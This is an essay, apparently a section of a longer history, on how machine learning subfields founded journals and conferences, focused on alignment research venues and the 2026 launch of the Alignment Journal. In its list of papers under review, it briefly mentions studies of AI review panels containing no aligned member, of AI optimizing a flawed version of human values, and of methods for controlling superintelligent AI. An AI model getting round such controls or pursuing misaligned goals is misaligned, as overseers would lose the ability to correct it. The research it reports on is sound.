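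The Journal of Data-centric Machine Learning Research (DMLR) opened for submissions in October 2023. Its scope is a better argument for founding it than the wait for conference deadlines, because TMLR had accepted submissions year-round since 2022. Data papers also fit poorly into anonymous review, since a dataset's host often reveals who made it, so DMLR lets reviewers see authors' names. Its founders made it part of the JMLR family instead of building everything themselves.

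### Distill

Olah and Carter, who both worked at Google Brain, launched *Distill* on 20 March 2017 to publish clear, interactive explanations of machine learning. Its backers included OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research. Carter and Olah (2017), in *Distill*, argued that science depends on people understanding results as well as discovering them. Conferences and journals published PDFs, which could not include the interactive diagrams that web pages could. People who made interactive articles therefore had nowhere to publish them and got no academic credit. Olah and Carter planned to offer a journal, prizes, and software for making such articles.

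Nielsen (2017), a member of *Distill*'s steering committee, hoped for more ambitious articles, in which readers could change a model, test a hypothesis and see the result immediately. Most of the early articles explained existing methods. One of the best known, by Gabriel Goh, used interactive diagrams to explain momentum, a technique for training models faster. While building the diagrams, Goh found gaps in his own understanding of momentum.

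The review process was also unusual. Each article had a public repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and reviewers commented there. Readers could see how an article had changed and suggest corrections after publication. The editors also helped authors improve an article's design and writing before deciding whether to accept it, since few researchers had all the skills such an article required.

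By August 2018 *Distill* had published 12 papers and had more than a million readers. The papers averaged 23 citations each, which Distill (2018) calculated would put it in the top 2% of journals, though the editors conceded that a high average is easier for a journal that publishes very little. But helping authors could take an editor 20 to 80 hours per article, and the editors were volunteers with full-time research jobs. The editors also found it hard to coach authors and then judge them, and some authors got slow, indecisive reviews as a result.

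The editors tried to fix this in 2018. They formalized the review process, planned less time-consuming ways to help authors with each paper, and looked for more editors. Because few people worked on interactive explanation, editors often had social ties to authors, and the journal had to bring in independent editors. The journal's editors expected this problem to shrink as the team grew, and considered expanding to other sciences partly to find more people.

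On 2 July 2021, Distill's editors announced a one-year hiatus that they said might last indefinitely. Distill (2021) reported that several volunteers had burned out. By then reviewing had become slow and much like an ordinary journal's, and the editors were not sure it was worth the delay to authors.

They also no longer believed in the journal's original purpose. In their experience, liberal institutions gave credit for a good interactive article wherever it appeared, while conservative ones were not swayed by its publication in a journal. The effort and the rare combination of scientific and design skills required, rather than a lack of venues, kept people from writing such articles.

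Some of the editors' best work conflicted with running a journal. When they spent tens of hours on a paper, authors sometimes offered to make them coauthors, but a coauthor cannot decide independently whether to publish it. The editors also wrote many of the journal's articles themselves because few others could. Critics saw this as self-promotion, and *Distill* held back several of these articles to avoid looking corrupt. Authors also no longer needed the journal to publish. David Ha and collaborators had used *Distill*'s free template to put articles on standalone websites, and the editors expected most papers to appear this way or on archives like the arXiv.

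The *Distill* editors' account is unusually candid, but it supports a narrower conclusion than they drew. Most of the exhausting work was design and coaching, which an ordinary journal does not attempt. Their claim about credit is an impression, not backed by a survey, and it concerns an unfamiliar kind of article. *Distill* does show that a journal run by a few enthusiasts can fail even with famous backers, money and a large audience if it has too few people able to do the editing.

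### The Reinforcement Learning Journal

Reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn by trial and error, gained both the Reinforcement Learning Conference (RLC) and the *Reinforcement Learning Journal* in 2024. According to its website, the journal is independent, and the conference is an associated event where authors can present their articles.

In practice, RLJ works like proceedings. Papers that RLC accepts appear as RLJ articles, according to Sony's *RLC 2024*, and Reinforcement Learning Journal's *RLJ 2026* (2026) calls its 2026 volume "the pre-proceedings for the RLC 2026." The editors of that issue were also the conference's program chairs. RLJ has one deadline a year, so an author who finishes a paper in April has to wait until the following March to submit it. The word "journal" may still help authors at universities that prefer journal articles, as it does in computer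 graphics.

The founders set out to create a conference. Co-founder Glen Berseth told the podcast TalkRL that the large conferences did not always focus mainly on reinforcement learning problems, and that computer vision might have advanced faster because it had its own conferences. Reinforcement learning researchers had relied on a NeurIPS workshop to meet each other. When they learned that nobody had planned one, Amy Zhang suggested starting a conference. The founders also wanted students to get more credit than they would for a workshop paper.

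They did change how reviewing worked. Each paper gets two reviewers instead of the usual three or four. A senior reviewer who knows the topic checks that the paper is correct and new, and gives detailed advice. The second reviewer can be less specialized. Berseth argued that overworked reviewers write worse reviews, so adding more reviews does not always reduce noise. He also did not want reviewers to guess how valuable a paper would become, because even experts do this badly. TMLR had adopted a similar principle two years earlier.

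UMass Amherst reported that the first Reinforcement Learning Conference drew 550 people and accepted 115 of nearly 300 submissions. At two reviews per submission, that is about 600 reviews, compared with 900 to 1,200 at the usual three or four. But the plan relies on senior reviewers, who are the hardest to find, and one careless reviewer does more damage when there are only two.

### Journals that publishers launched

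Publishers and learned societies have launched AI journals too, and researchers have sometimes opposed them. In 2018 Lawrence reported in the *Guardian* that more than 3,000 researchers had joined in refusing to submit to, review for or edit a new journal under the Nature brand. They objected to closed access and author fees, much as *Machine Learning*'s editors had objected to subscriptions in 2001.

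IOP Publishing avoided this objection when it announced *AI Horizons* in September 2026. Authors and readers pay nothing, because sponsors cover the costs. The partners are the Eastern Institute of Technology in Ningbo, a Chinese provincial science association and an association of young scientists (Holst, 2026, *Scientific organisations unite to launch AI Horizons*). The institute houses the editorial office. The journal covers AI for science and engineering along with "spatiotemporal, embodied and quantum intelligence," which no single research community studies as a whole. Its sponsors hope to build a community around it, whereas Grossberg and the founders of DMLR started with researchers who already had papers but nowhere suitable to send them.

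The Royal Statistical Society, a society of researchers, founded a data science and AI journal with Oxford University Press as publisher. It was the society's first new journal since 1952, according to Real World Data Science's *New open access journal* (2024). But it covers fields from econometrics to bioinformatics, so it is not a subfield journal. The AI journals that appeared after 2020 do not amount to a revival, because only DMLR and the medical imaging journal came from researchers in a subfield and had their own editorial process.

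### Why subfields founded conferences instead

The arXiv partly explains why founding a journal has become less urgent since the 1980s. When Grossberg's papers came back unreviewed, rejected authors had few other ways to reach readers, whereas today they can post their work on the arXiv. *Distill* fits this explanation well, because the arXiv could not display its interactive articles. However, the arXiv makes proceedings just as unnecessary for distribution as journals, and subfields have kept founding conferences that publish them, so it does not explain why researchers preferred conferences.

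Existing journals may also have left little need for new ones. JMLR has run special issues on timely topics and has a separate track for open-source software, with its own editors and reviewing criteria. Researchers in causal learning could send some of their work to the *Journal of Causal Inference*, which began in 2013. But computational linguists founded TACL even though their society already had a journal, and DMLR's founders knew JMLR and TMLR well. The new journals mostly offered something existing ones handled badly, such as interactive articles, data papers, or a quick decision with a conference talk attached. Fairness and language modeling papers usually look like other machine learning papers, so researchers in those areas had less reason to want their own journal.

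People most often cite hiring credit to explain why most subfields did not found journals. ELLIS, a European network of machine learning researchers, lists 30 approved top venues, of which only eight are journals. Washington State University's *CS Publication Venues* accepts journals too, but puts an asterisk beside conferences that appear in CSRankings, a popular ranking of departments. Such lists give authors a good reason to send their best work to NeurIPS instead of a new journal.

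Credit does not give researchers a reason to send a paper to a new conference. ELLIS's list includes ICLR, FAccT and COLT, as well as TACL and the computer vision journal, but none of the four conferences in the table that began after 2020. The list has mistakes (it calls the ACL the "Association for Computational Learning"), so a single omission means little, but the pattern suggests that new journals and conferences both have to build a reputation. Credit helps explain why subfield venues stay small, but it explains much less about whether a subfield founds a journal or a conference.

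Cheap proceedings made conferences easier to start. To publish a volume in the series that Neil Lawrence launched through JMLR, organizers email a description of the event and its review process, with the editors' names and short CVs, according to PMLR, the series' website. By contrast, Collins and Lin needed months of meetings before they could recruit editors. The series had reached 38 volumes by March 2015, according to *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research*, and dblp lists volume 226 under 2023. Of the six conferences in the table that began after 2010, FAccT, AutoML and CLeaR published their first proceedings there. ICLR, RLC and COLM started without it, so the series was helpful but not necessary. JMLR had also shown that a journal could cost very little.

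The larger difference was labor. Conference organizers and journal editors are both usually unpaid, but a program committee's work ends with the conference, while a journal with rolling submission needs editors year-round. *Distill* is the clearest case of volunteers burning out, though its demands were extreme. TACL divided the work among 35 action editors, which was easier for a society with thousands of members than it would have been for a new subfield. People who could edit a journal also had other work to do. Joaquin Vanschoren, for example, helped edit the proceedings of a 2016 workshop on automated machine learning, listed by dblp, and later became a founding editor of DMLR.

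Journals are hard to keep going because they take so much labor, but the founders of the Reinforcement Learning Conference also took on a great deal of work, because they wanted to meet. Scott Niekum, one of the organizers, told UMass Amherst that they wanted a smaller and more focused conversation than was possible at events with over 15,000 attendees. At a conference they could both meet and publish, while a journal would have added only a place to publish, and members of the scattered subfield could already read each other's papers on the arXiv.

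## Where alignment research was published, and the new Alignment Journal

Before October 2026, alignment researchers published mainly on a web forum, on the arXiv and at machine learning conferences, and AI companies published reports on their own websites. Researchers who ran experiments could often find a conference with suitable reviewers. Those who worked on theory or philosophy had a harder time, and often the only feedback they got was comments from forum readers. Several people proposed a journal for such work, but other researchers objected, and none of the proposals led to a journal until 2026.

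### The Alignment Forum and the arXiv

Much of the early research came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, and from people who wrote on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI. The Alignment Forum, a site for technical research, opened on 29 October 2018. It replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which had started around 2015, according to *AI Alignment Forum*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki.

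The Alignment Forum's founders wrote that two decades earlier they "might have invested heavily in the development of a conference or a journal" (quoted in Pablo 2022). With the internet available, they instead chose a forum, where leading researchers could discuss new ideas and newcomers could learn the field.

Members of the Alignment Forum could post an idea and get replies within hours. Everyone else had to post on LessWrong and hope that a member or moderator would promote the post to the forum. One user worried that researchers from outside the community would react badly to being told that they had to go through a site about rationality to post on a safety forum.

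A dataset of alignment writing assembled in 2022 contains 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, 1,326 from blogs and personal websites, 707 full-length papers from the arXiv, and 372 full-length papers from elsewhere. Forum posts outnumbered arXiv papers about three to one, though a post may be only a few paragraphs long. About two-thirds of the full-length papers came from the arXiv. The dataset records where the researchers obtained each text, so it does not show how many of the arXiv papers had also appeared at a conference.

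### Conferences and workshops

Conferences became more open to alignment research over time. In a 2021 discussion, one researcher estimated that leading AI venues had published about ten safety papers in the previous year, and noted that several conferences had added safety keywords, which helped match papers to sympathetic reviewers. AAAI, a large general AI conference, added a special track on alignment for its January 2026 meeting.

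Workshops accepted work at an earlier stage. The Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker, a list of calls for papers, includes a 2026 ICML workshop that took position papers, policy papers and works in progress. The workshop was non-archival, and workshop papers count for little in an academic career.

Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025) argued in *Proceedings of ILIAD* that alignment work at conferences and in industry leaned heavily toward near-term concerns and ideas that could be tested by experiment. They thought this was partly justified, because capable models now existed to test, but conceptual, mathematical and long-term research still had no good place to be published. They also wrote that some academics considered alignment researchers sloppy and ignorant of earlier literature, while some alignment researchers considered academics slow and unwilling to face the hard problems.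 Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel found much truth in both views and wanted a venue that would bring the two groups together.

### ILIAD and ODYSSEY

They tried such a venue at ILIAD, an alignment conference that drew about 120 people to Berkeley in August and September 2024. Its proceedings contained nine workshop papers. The organizers had been unsure whether they would get enough submissions, but they got enough and were satisfied with the quality. However, they randomly assigned each author two papers to review, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. The issue also took about eight months to appear. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel called the delay "silly" and set a maximum of two months for the next one.

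The second conference, ODYSSEY, took place in August 2025. ILIAD describes it as a mathematically focused meeting of more than 100 people, where participants could propose and lead their own sessions. For its proceedings, the organizers made submissions public during review, paid the reviewers, and asked one reviewer of each accepted paper to write a "reviewer abstract" to appear beside the authors' own. The proceedings were non-archival, so authors risked little by submitting. The organizers generally turned away papers that another venue could review well, including almost all interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model.

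The reviewer abstracts were more informative than an acceptance decision alone. One ODYSSEY paper, by Abram Demski, proved results about when an agent that follows a particular decision theory will trust itself enough not to modify itself. Its reviewer, Daniel Alexander Herrmann, explained the theorems, then warned that they rested on strong assumptions and that readers hoping for surprising mathematics might find the proofs anticlimactic. Herrmann still recommended a careful reading to people interested in how to evaluate decision theories. An author is unlikely to write such warnings so plainly, and readers don't see them when a conference publishes only its decision.

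### Earlier proposals for a journal

People had been asking for an alignment journal for years. *Idea Open Access AI Safety Journal*, a short LessWrong post, suggested that a journal would make the field more visible and give researchers a respectable place for rigorous ideas outside the mainstream. It also listed reasons against starting one: preprints might be good enough, and editing would take people away from research.

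The main worry in the comments was respectability. One reader warned that a weak journal could make AI safety look like a fringe field with its own outlet, and doubted that anyone could prevent this without a senior machine learning researcher. The author guessed that the chance of success was perhaps 10% and thought that was enough to justify trying. The reader replied that a half-hearted attempt could do lasting harm, because people would be less willing to join a better one later.

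*The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* (2021) set out a fuller plan. It argued that conference reviewers seldom judged papers by their contribution to alignment, and that forum comments were rarely as deep as a proper review. Researchers got their best feedback in private documents shared with colleagues, which newcomers could not see. The proposed journal would publish its reviews, require authors to explain how their work would help align AI, and ask for a separate document on any dangerous information in the work.

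Several researchers objected. One argued that the field already had arXiv and conferences, which were faster than journals, and that a separate journal would isolate safety researchers from the rest of AI and do little for their careers. Another reported hearing colleagues dismiss safety papers because they had appeared in an existing journal on artificial general intelligence. A third doubted that peer review gave useful feedback, and said the only helpful comment they had received from a referee in physics was about a typo.

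The most detailed objection was about timing. The commenter argued that a journal mainly certifies quality, which it can do only if it has prestige. The commenter also said that safety papers were getting into NeurIPS and AAAI more easily each year, and that their authors would then review the next year's safety papers. A new journal might interrupt this progress. The commenter expected the balance to shift in favor of a journal in one and a half to three years, if conferences were by then rejecting many great safety papers or if enough professors at top universities could give a journal prestige.

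The proposal included a good reply to the worry about careers. Computer scientists get hired for their conference papers, so they would lose nothing by publishing extended versions in a journal. But this reply doesn't address work that conferences reject, which was much of the reason for having a journal.

Around the beginning of 2023, the debate resumed under a LessWrong post, *Review AI Alignment posts to help figure out how to make a proper AI Alignment review*. One commenter said alignment researchers avoided reviewed venues because decisions were slow (four months was considered good), few reviewers knew the subject, and many researchers had never learned to write the kind of paper that machine learning conferences accept. The commenter was considering a funded journal that would pay for careful reviews and finish the first round in two weeks. Another reader thought a journal would divide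 people's attention and preferred to fund reviews on the Alignment Forum.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, was not optimistic about a review process either. Shah often found alignment work confused or poorly argued, but expected reviewers to miss the same problems and to repeat old disagreements about which research was worth doing. Someone replied that reviewers don't have to be better thinkers than the author, as long as they make different mistakes. Shah accepted the point but still did not expect reviewers to catch the errors.

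According to a further comment, earlier plans failed because people mostly didn't know how to run a journal well and were busy with other things. On this account, the obstacle was more a shortage of labor than a decision that the field should not have a journal.

### The founding of the Alignment Journal

Jess Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research who had helped run the ILIAD proceedings, and Dan MacKinlay, formerly a research scientist at Australia's national science agency, took on that work. In early 2026 the Alignment Journal announced that it was looking for authors, reviewers and editors. Riedel and MacKinlay thought alignment lacked good peer review because reviewers had little reason to do it well. They also thought existing venues lacked the right reviewers for some kinds of work. They wanted papers that deserved more rigorous review than a blog post gets but were unlikely to be accepted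 by a machine learning conference, for instance because they did not improve a score on a standard benchmark.

The journal had four advisers when it was announced and seven by the time it opened. The advisory board includes Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist; Paul Christiano, an originator of training AI systems on human feedback; and Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026. Advisers do not normally handle papers. The eight senior editors make the scholarly decisions: Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Vanessa Kosoy, Jan Kulveit, Seth Lazar, Daniel Murfet, Tim Rudner, Andrew Saxe and Benjamin Van Roy. A senior editor usually recruits an action editor for each paper and supervises the review.

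The senior editors include professors at MIT, Stanford and University College London. Their involvement largely answers the old objection that a journal would need established researchers behind it, although their reputations cannot guarantee that people will respect the papers. JMLR's editors were also well known, but they could recruit authors from an existing journal.

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, paid for the journal's first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave additional support, and NTT Research contributed in kind. Principles of Intelligence, a nonprofit that also houses ILIAD, is the journal's legal parent for now. The founders expect to make the journal an independent nonprofit later.

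Riedel had said that submissions would begin in April at the earliest. The editors later began inviting selected papers, and opened the journal to everyone on 22 October. On that day, the Alignment Journal's home page listed four papers under review and none that it had published:

- A paper on delegating approval to AI reviewers gives conditions under which a panel can keep another AI safe even if no member of the panel is aligned.
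- Another models what happens when an AI optimizes hard for an imperfect version of human values.
- A third extends a theorem that sufficiently general agents must contain a model of their world, so that it also covers agents that act randomly and see only part of their surroundings.
- The "Superalignment Anti-Literature Review" examines the limitations of proposed methods for controlling superintelligent AI.

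Three of the four papers are mainly theoretical, which fits the journal's aims. The four needed nine reviewers in total, and the editors had three. This shortfall is hard to interpret without knowing how long each paper had been listed.

### What the journal accepts

The editors want papers whose main claim "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark." These could include theorems, analyzed safety protocols, and conceptual arguments precise enough to be shown wrong. The editors welcome experiments that test such a claim, and they also want rigorous studies of misalignment in the most advanced AI systems. They encourage negative results, including counterexamples, refutations of published work, and formalization attempts that failed for a reason the author can explain.

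An accepted paper has to meet three criteria:

- **Correctness:** readers should be able to believe its claims. Serious caveats belong somewhere prominent, such as the abstract, and results that are hard to reproduce count against it.
- **Insight:** it has to improve the principled understanding of intelligent systems. A better benchmark score is not enough, but a paper that usefully synthesizes known results can qualify.
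- **Value:** for at least a few people in the field, nothing else should be more worth reading at the moment.

The last criterion is much stricter than TMLR's, which requires only that some readers be interested. The editors suggest that papers that might someday be useful to someone go to the arXiv or to venues that check only correctness. The stricter criterion should keep the journal short enough to read, but it again requires judgments about importance, on which conference reviewers often disagree. It is easier to apply than it sounds, though, because a paper only has to matter a great deal to a few people.

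The editors decline several kinds of paper without review, including benchmarks and datasets, evaluations of model capabilities or tendencies that offer no theoretical or conceptual advance, and interpretability findings without a formal claim about what such findings can establish. They also decline training methods that lack a principled basis and are judged mainly by performance, attacks and defenses that do not engage with theory, position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution, and surveys without deep synthesis. For now, they are unlikely to review work on AI governance, security engineering or how people interact with AI.

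The journal covers the foundations of alignment, so a large share of current safety research is still published at conferences and on companies' own websites. This division is reasonable, since experimental papers already had places to be published. But it makes the journal's name a little misleading, because the journal leaves out much of what alignment researchers do every day.

Every submission to the Alignment Journal must already be public as a preprint under its authors' names, unless the appropriate archive does not allow that kind of paper. The exception applies to surveys and position papers, which arXiv's computer science section accepts only after peer review. A good survey of alignment theory can now get that review from people who know the subject.

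### Paying reviewers

Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues, in *An Alignment Journal*, a design post from April 2026, proposed paying roughly $500 to $2,000 per review. They offered the following scale as a starting point. A reviewer earns $100 plus $20 for each page, not counting appendices, and the editor doubles this for an excellent review. Each week before the nominal four-week deadline adds $100, and writing the reviewer abstract adds $300. For a paper of *p* pages reviewed *w* weeks early, the pay in dollars is

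*q*(100 + 20*p*) + 100*w* + 300*s*,

where *q* is 2 for an excellent review and 1 otherwise, and *s* is 1 for the reviewer who writes the abstract and 0 for the others.

A reviewer who finishes an ordinary review of a 20-page paper a week early earns $500 + $100 = $600. A reviewer who finishes an excellent review of the same paper two weeks early and also writes the abstract earns $1,000 + $200 + $300 = $1,500. An excellent review doubles the base pay but not the bonuses.

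| | ODYSSEY, 2025 | Alignment Journal, proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | $200 | $100 plus $20 a page |
| Excellent review | $400 | Twice that |
| Early review | No bonus | $100 a week |
| Reviewer abstract | $100 | $300 |
| Estimated cost per paper | About $850 | About $3,000 |

The ODYSSEY figure comes from an average of 2.5 reviews at $300 each, plus $100 for the abstract. The organizers published this estimate before sending the payments, so they could not say how reviewers felt about them. First reports had arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer authors after the conference. The slower replies might be a reason to pay for the whole exchange, as Riedel and colleagues suggested, though the conference deadline could also explain why the first reports were on time.

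The journal also pays reviewers more than The Unjournal, which pays experts to evaluate research publicly, mainly in economics and policy. The Unjournal's *For prospective evaluators* offers $100 to $300 for an evaluation, plus $100 for promptness. Riedel and colleagues argued that $3,000 for careful reviews is a small addition to the cost of producing a typical American research paper, which they estimated at $50,000 to $200,000.

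JMLR kept its costs low by relying on volunteers. Paying reviewers is affordable only while a journal is small. At $3,000 per paper, reviewing the roughly 1,800 papers TMLR received in 2024 would cost $5.4 million.

Riedel and colleagues listed several risks of paying reviewers. Payment might make people less willing to review for its own sake, lead to quarrels over what counts as excellent, or tempt editors to favor their friends. Government employees and foreign students often cannot accept the money, and a donation to a charity of their choice instead is a weaker incentive. The journal does pay reviewers, with a bonus for early reviews, according to its home page, which does not list the rates.

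### How review works

The editors list each paper publicly once it has passed an initial check, and anyone can volunteer to review it. The editor decides whether a volunteer has the right expertise and also invites other reviewers, usually no more than one of whom the authors suggested. *SciPost Physics* already lets researchers volunteer in a similar way. The method should attract reviewers who want to read the paper, which most conferences cannot do when they assign thousands of papers at once. But listing papers publicly lets readers infer which ones the journal rejected, and this may discourage some authors.

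Reviewers know who the authors are, since the preprint is public. Under the April plan, authors do not learn who the reviewers are during the review, and the discussion is confidential. The editors normally publish the reviewers' names if they accept the paper. Reviewers of rejected papers stay anonymous, but the authors may publish the exchange if they think the reviews were unfair.

One reviewer then writes the public summary, drawing on the whole discussion. The authors do not have to agree with all of it, but they can ask for changes and can withdraw the paper if the editor cannot find wording that both sides accept. This gives authors some power to soften criticism, since reviewers and editors will not want to lose a paper after all that work. Riedel and colleagues had expected conflicts over the summaries at ODYSSEY, but very few occurred.

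The founders planned to let authors and reviewers use AI freely but hold them responsible for the result. They thought a ban would be impossible to enforce and probably unwise. They also considered paying about $30 to $50 per paper for a report from a specialized AI review service. Reviewers would see this report only after submitting their own, so that it would not steer them all toward the same points. The founders were developing AI tools for editors that would suggest reviewers from neighboring fields and flag errors that an editor could check quickly.

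They took some encouragement from AAAI-26, which gave all 22,977 papers in full review an AI-written review without a score. Survey respondents rated these reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, especially at finding technical errors. But the AI reviews were weak at judging a paper's overall significance, and only 13.8% of reviewers said the AI review had changed their evaluation. AI may therefore help the journal more with checking correctness than with deciding whether a paper is worth reading.

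### Why a journal and not a conference

Riedel and colleagues knew that machine learning researchers prefer conferences, but gave several reasons for starting a journal instead. They wanted to publish papers continuously. A yearly deadline is less of a problem in a field with many conferences, because authors can submit to the next one, but alignment theory had no such series. Their main aim was to provide reviews, and organizing a meeting would have added a lot of work. They could also add a meeting later.

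The other reasons concern reviewers. A conference can make its editors' job easier by recruiting reviewers from the people who submit papers, but this was less useful to a journal that wanted mathematicians, philosophers and other outsiders to review alignment papers. The problem had appeared on a small scale in the first ILIAD proceedings, where authors reviewed each other's work without knowing the subject. Riedel and colleagues granted that deadlines make people work faster, but thought they also make reviewers careless. They hoped to get the speed by paying for early reviews and setting periodic deadlines for awards.

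These are sensible reasons for a small field with money to spend, but they don't fully address Vardi's point that authors value a decision by a known date. Riedel hoped to publish papers about a month after submission, but did not expect the journal to be that fast at first. Because reviewers had four weeks for the first reviews alone, meeting that goal would require most of them to finish early and most papers to need little revision.

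The journal is also archival, unlike the ODYSSEY proceedings, so authors cannot publish the same paper both in the journal and at NeurIPS. The editors will consider a substantially extended conference paper, under a policy borrowed from JMLR. Riedel and colleagues acknowledged that the restriction might put off researchers wary of a new journal, but they accepted the risk because archival publications command more respect. A student whose paper could get into NeurIPS will probably be safer choosing the conference for some years, but the restriction matters little to a theorist whose work conferences keep rejecting.

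### Readers' criticisms

Readers on LessWrong, where the founders posted their plans for comment, asked whether the journal would take very abstract philosophy. One argued that most of the key questions in alignment were philosophical. Riedel replied that the journal could review a field well only if it had a good editor in that field, and that seeming even slightly soft could hurt a new technical journal. But Riedel also saw no point in a journal that excluded "the sort of work that actually matters," and asked for examples of papers it should take. The scope the editors later announced includes moral philosophy and metaethics, and Lazar, one of the senior editors, is a philosopher. Speculative essays still seem unlikely to meet the journal's requirement of precision.

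Another reader questioned the word "alignment," since much of the theory the founders wanted concerns AI that might be safe without sharing human values. Others thought the announcement sounded as if it were written for LessWrong and would put off ordinary academics. This complaint was serious because the journal hopes to attract reviewers from other disciplines. Riedel answered that the founders just tended to talk that way, and promised more conventional wording.

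Some readers worried about selective reporting, with companies publicizing their successes and safety researchers publicizing the most alarming failures. They suggested accepting studies based on their design, before anyone knew the results. Riedel considered this a low priority for a theoretical journal and thought requiring it would accomplish little as long as authors could publish elsewhere without it. The founders also did not plan to publish replications at first, because they wanted to keep the scope narrow. Both positions are easier to accept for theorems than for the studies of misaligned models that the editors now invite.

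One reader suggested keeping out worthless AI-written papers by having authors put down a deposit, which they would lose if reviewers judged the submission to be junk. Riedel pointed to *Quantum*, a physics journal that charges about $700 to publish but waives the fee for anyone who asks. It had not been overrun, apparently because its editors rejected bad papers before review. Riedel expected the Alignment Journal's editors to do the same at first, though TMLR's experience in 2026 suggests they may need more help if the journal becomes popular.

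A reader asked what would happen if an AI company offered the journal money in the hope of making its favored kind of research more prestigious. Riedel thought the risk of bias, and of the appearance of bias, outweighed the benefit of such funding, but would consider personal donations from current or former employees. Riedel hoped for a broad base of donors like the arXiv's. A broad base will matter more after the first year, because the journal needs a steady income to pay for reviews.

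The founders warned that the journal could fail by becoming a bottleneck for people chasing status, or by wasting researchers' time. They promised to publish figures on its speed, reviewers' workload and authors' satisfaction, and to continue only if the community and the editors still thought it useful. Accepted papers will stay online even if the journal closes.

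## Whether the long lack of an alignment journal was a sign of immaturity

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, thought a science matures when its researchers come to share a paradigm, the achievements and standards that define what counts as a problem and a solution. In "The Route to Normal Science", a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he wrote that the founding of specialized journals had usually accompanied a group's first acceptance of a single paradigm. If he was right, the long lack of an alignment journal might mean that alignment researchers had no paradigm.

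### What Kuhn claimed

Kuhn's main example was research on electricity. In the early eighteenth century there were almost as many theories of electricity as there were important experimenters. Authors could not take any common beliefs for granted, so each had to rebuild the subject from its foundations, usually in a book for anyone interested. Benjamin Franklin's theory then won over most of the field, partly because it explained the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Sometime between 1740 and 1780, researchers stopped arguing about fundamentals and began writing articles for each other. Journals and paradigms may appear together because a short technical article only works if its readers already share the author's assumptions.

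Kuhn limited his remark in two ways. He made an exception for fields such as medicine, technology and law, which exist mainly to meet "an external social need." Alignment research arguably belongs with them, since people do it mostly to prevent harm from AI. He also restricted the pattern to a period that began about 150 years before he wrote and had only recently ended, when journals and societies "acquired a prestige of their own." After that, people could want a journal for its prestige whether or not their field had a paradigm.

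Kuhn's remark is about what was happening when journals appeared. He did not write that a group without a journal has no paradigm, and the remark does not imply it. Even if a new paradigm had preceded every journal in history, many groups with paradigms could have had no journal. Kuhn also named specialist societies and a place in the curriculum as signs of the same change, and he gave examples instead of counting fields.

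Kuhn revised the theory in a 1969 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. He wrote that even the rival schools of an immature field have paradigms of some kind, and that a field matures when it gets a paradigm that supplies puzzles and gives good researchers confidence that they can solve them.

The postscript also explains how to identify a scientific community. For large groups such as chemists, Kuhn thought it was usually enough to look at degrees, society memberships and the journals people read. For specialties of perhaps a hundred people, he recommended looking at who attends special conferences, who exchanges drafts and who cites whom. Alignment theory has been about that size, judging by the roughly 120 people at ILIAD in 2024. Even the broader meeting described in *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, drew just over 200 people,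 some of them policymakers. Kuhn's method for identifying groups this small does not depend on their having a journal.

### The case for immaturity

Even without Kuhn's remark about journals, the long lack of one could be a sign of immaturity. A journal depends on referees who broadly agree about what makes a paper good, and alignment researchers often say that their field lacks such agreement. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short explanation of the term, applies it to alignment and especially to agent foundations (the theoretical study of what agents are and how they reason), meaning that researchers have no generally accepted set of concepts, theories and methods. *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, an introduction on the Alignment Forum, also calls the field pre-paradigmatic and notes that people disagree about how hard the problem is.

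Complexity theorists, who study how much computation problems require, can usually tell what kind of result a new paper offers, such as a lower bound or a faster algorithm, and their training has taught them how to judge it. Alignment researchers have less guidance in judging a new paper. One may prove a theorem about idealized agents while another tests a language model and a third asks what human values are, and each may doubt that the others are working on the right problem.

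The new journal's founders ran into this difficulty, reporting that some kinds of alignment work had no suitable reviewers. The Alignment Journal's first announcement described "alignment" as a "broad and often contested label," and the founders left the editorial board to decide what it should eventually cover. The reader who asked whether the journal would take very abstract philosophy wrote that most of the key questions lie in areas without basic concepts or data, and expected speculative papers on them to be especially hard to review. Rohin Shah had earlier predicted that reviewers would just repeat old disagreements about which research was worth doing. These comments are the best evidence that immaturity itself hindered the creation of a journal.

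The first papers under review at the Alignment Journal give a more mixed picture. One surveys the limitations of 23 approaches to controlling superintelligent AI, including red teaming, AI debate and a shutdown button. This variety looks a little like the many theories of electricity before Franklin, but people working on a practical problem often try many approaches at once, and a review of cancer treatments could be just as long.

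Another of the papers extends a published theorem about agents' models of their world by removing two of its assumptions. Kuhn thought most research in a mature science was of this kind, working out an accepted result "under new or more stringent conditions." At least some alignment theorists therefore have foundations to build on, even if they borrowed many of them from reinforcement learning and game theory.

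The shortage of reviewers is also weaker evidence of immaturity than it seems, because established subfields report it too. Reinforcement learning is more than forty years old, yet the Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) acknowledged, when it announced its move to rolling submission, that assigning all reviewers at once had meant choosing them by availability and not necessarily by expertise. Researchers in a field can agree on a great deal and still be unable to find the right reviewer for a paper in a given month. Immaturity would show up as disagreement among reviewers who know the subject.

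### The case for inherited norms

Many alignment researchers had trained in machine learning, used its methods and hoped to be hired by people who counted papers at NeurIPS and ICML, so they would have had little reason to found a journal even if they had agreed about everything. Most machine learning subfields that started a venue after 2010 also chose a conference.

Reinforcement learning is the clearest example of how a field can mature without its own journal. Its researchers shared problems and methods for forty years before they started a venue of their own in 2024. That venue, the Reinforcement Learning Journal, worked like conference proceedings at first. It began accepting papers throughout the year only on 29 October 2026, one week after the Alignment Journal opened, and authors are still expected to present their papers at the associated conference.

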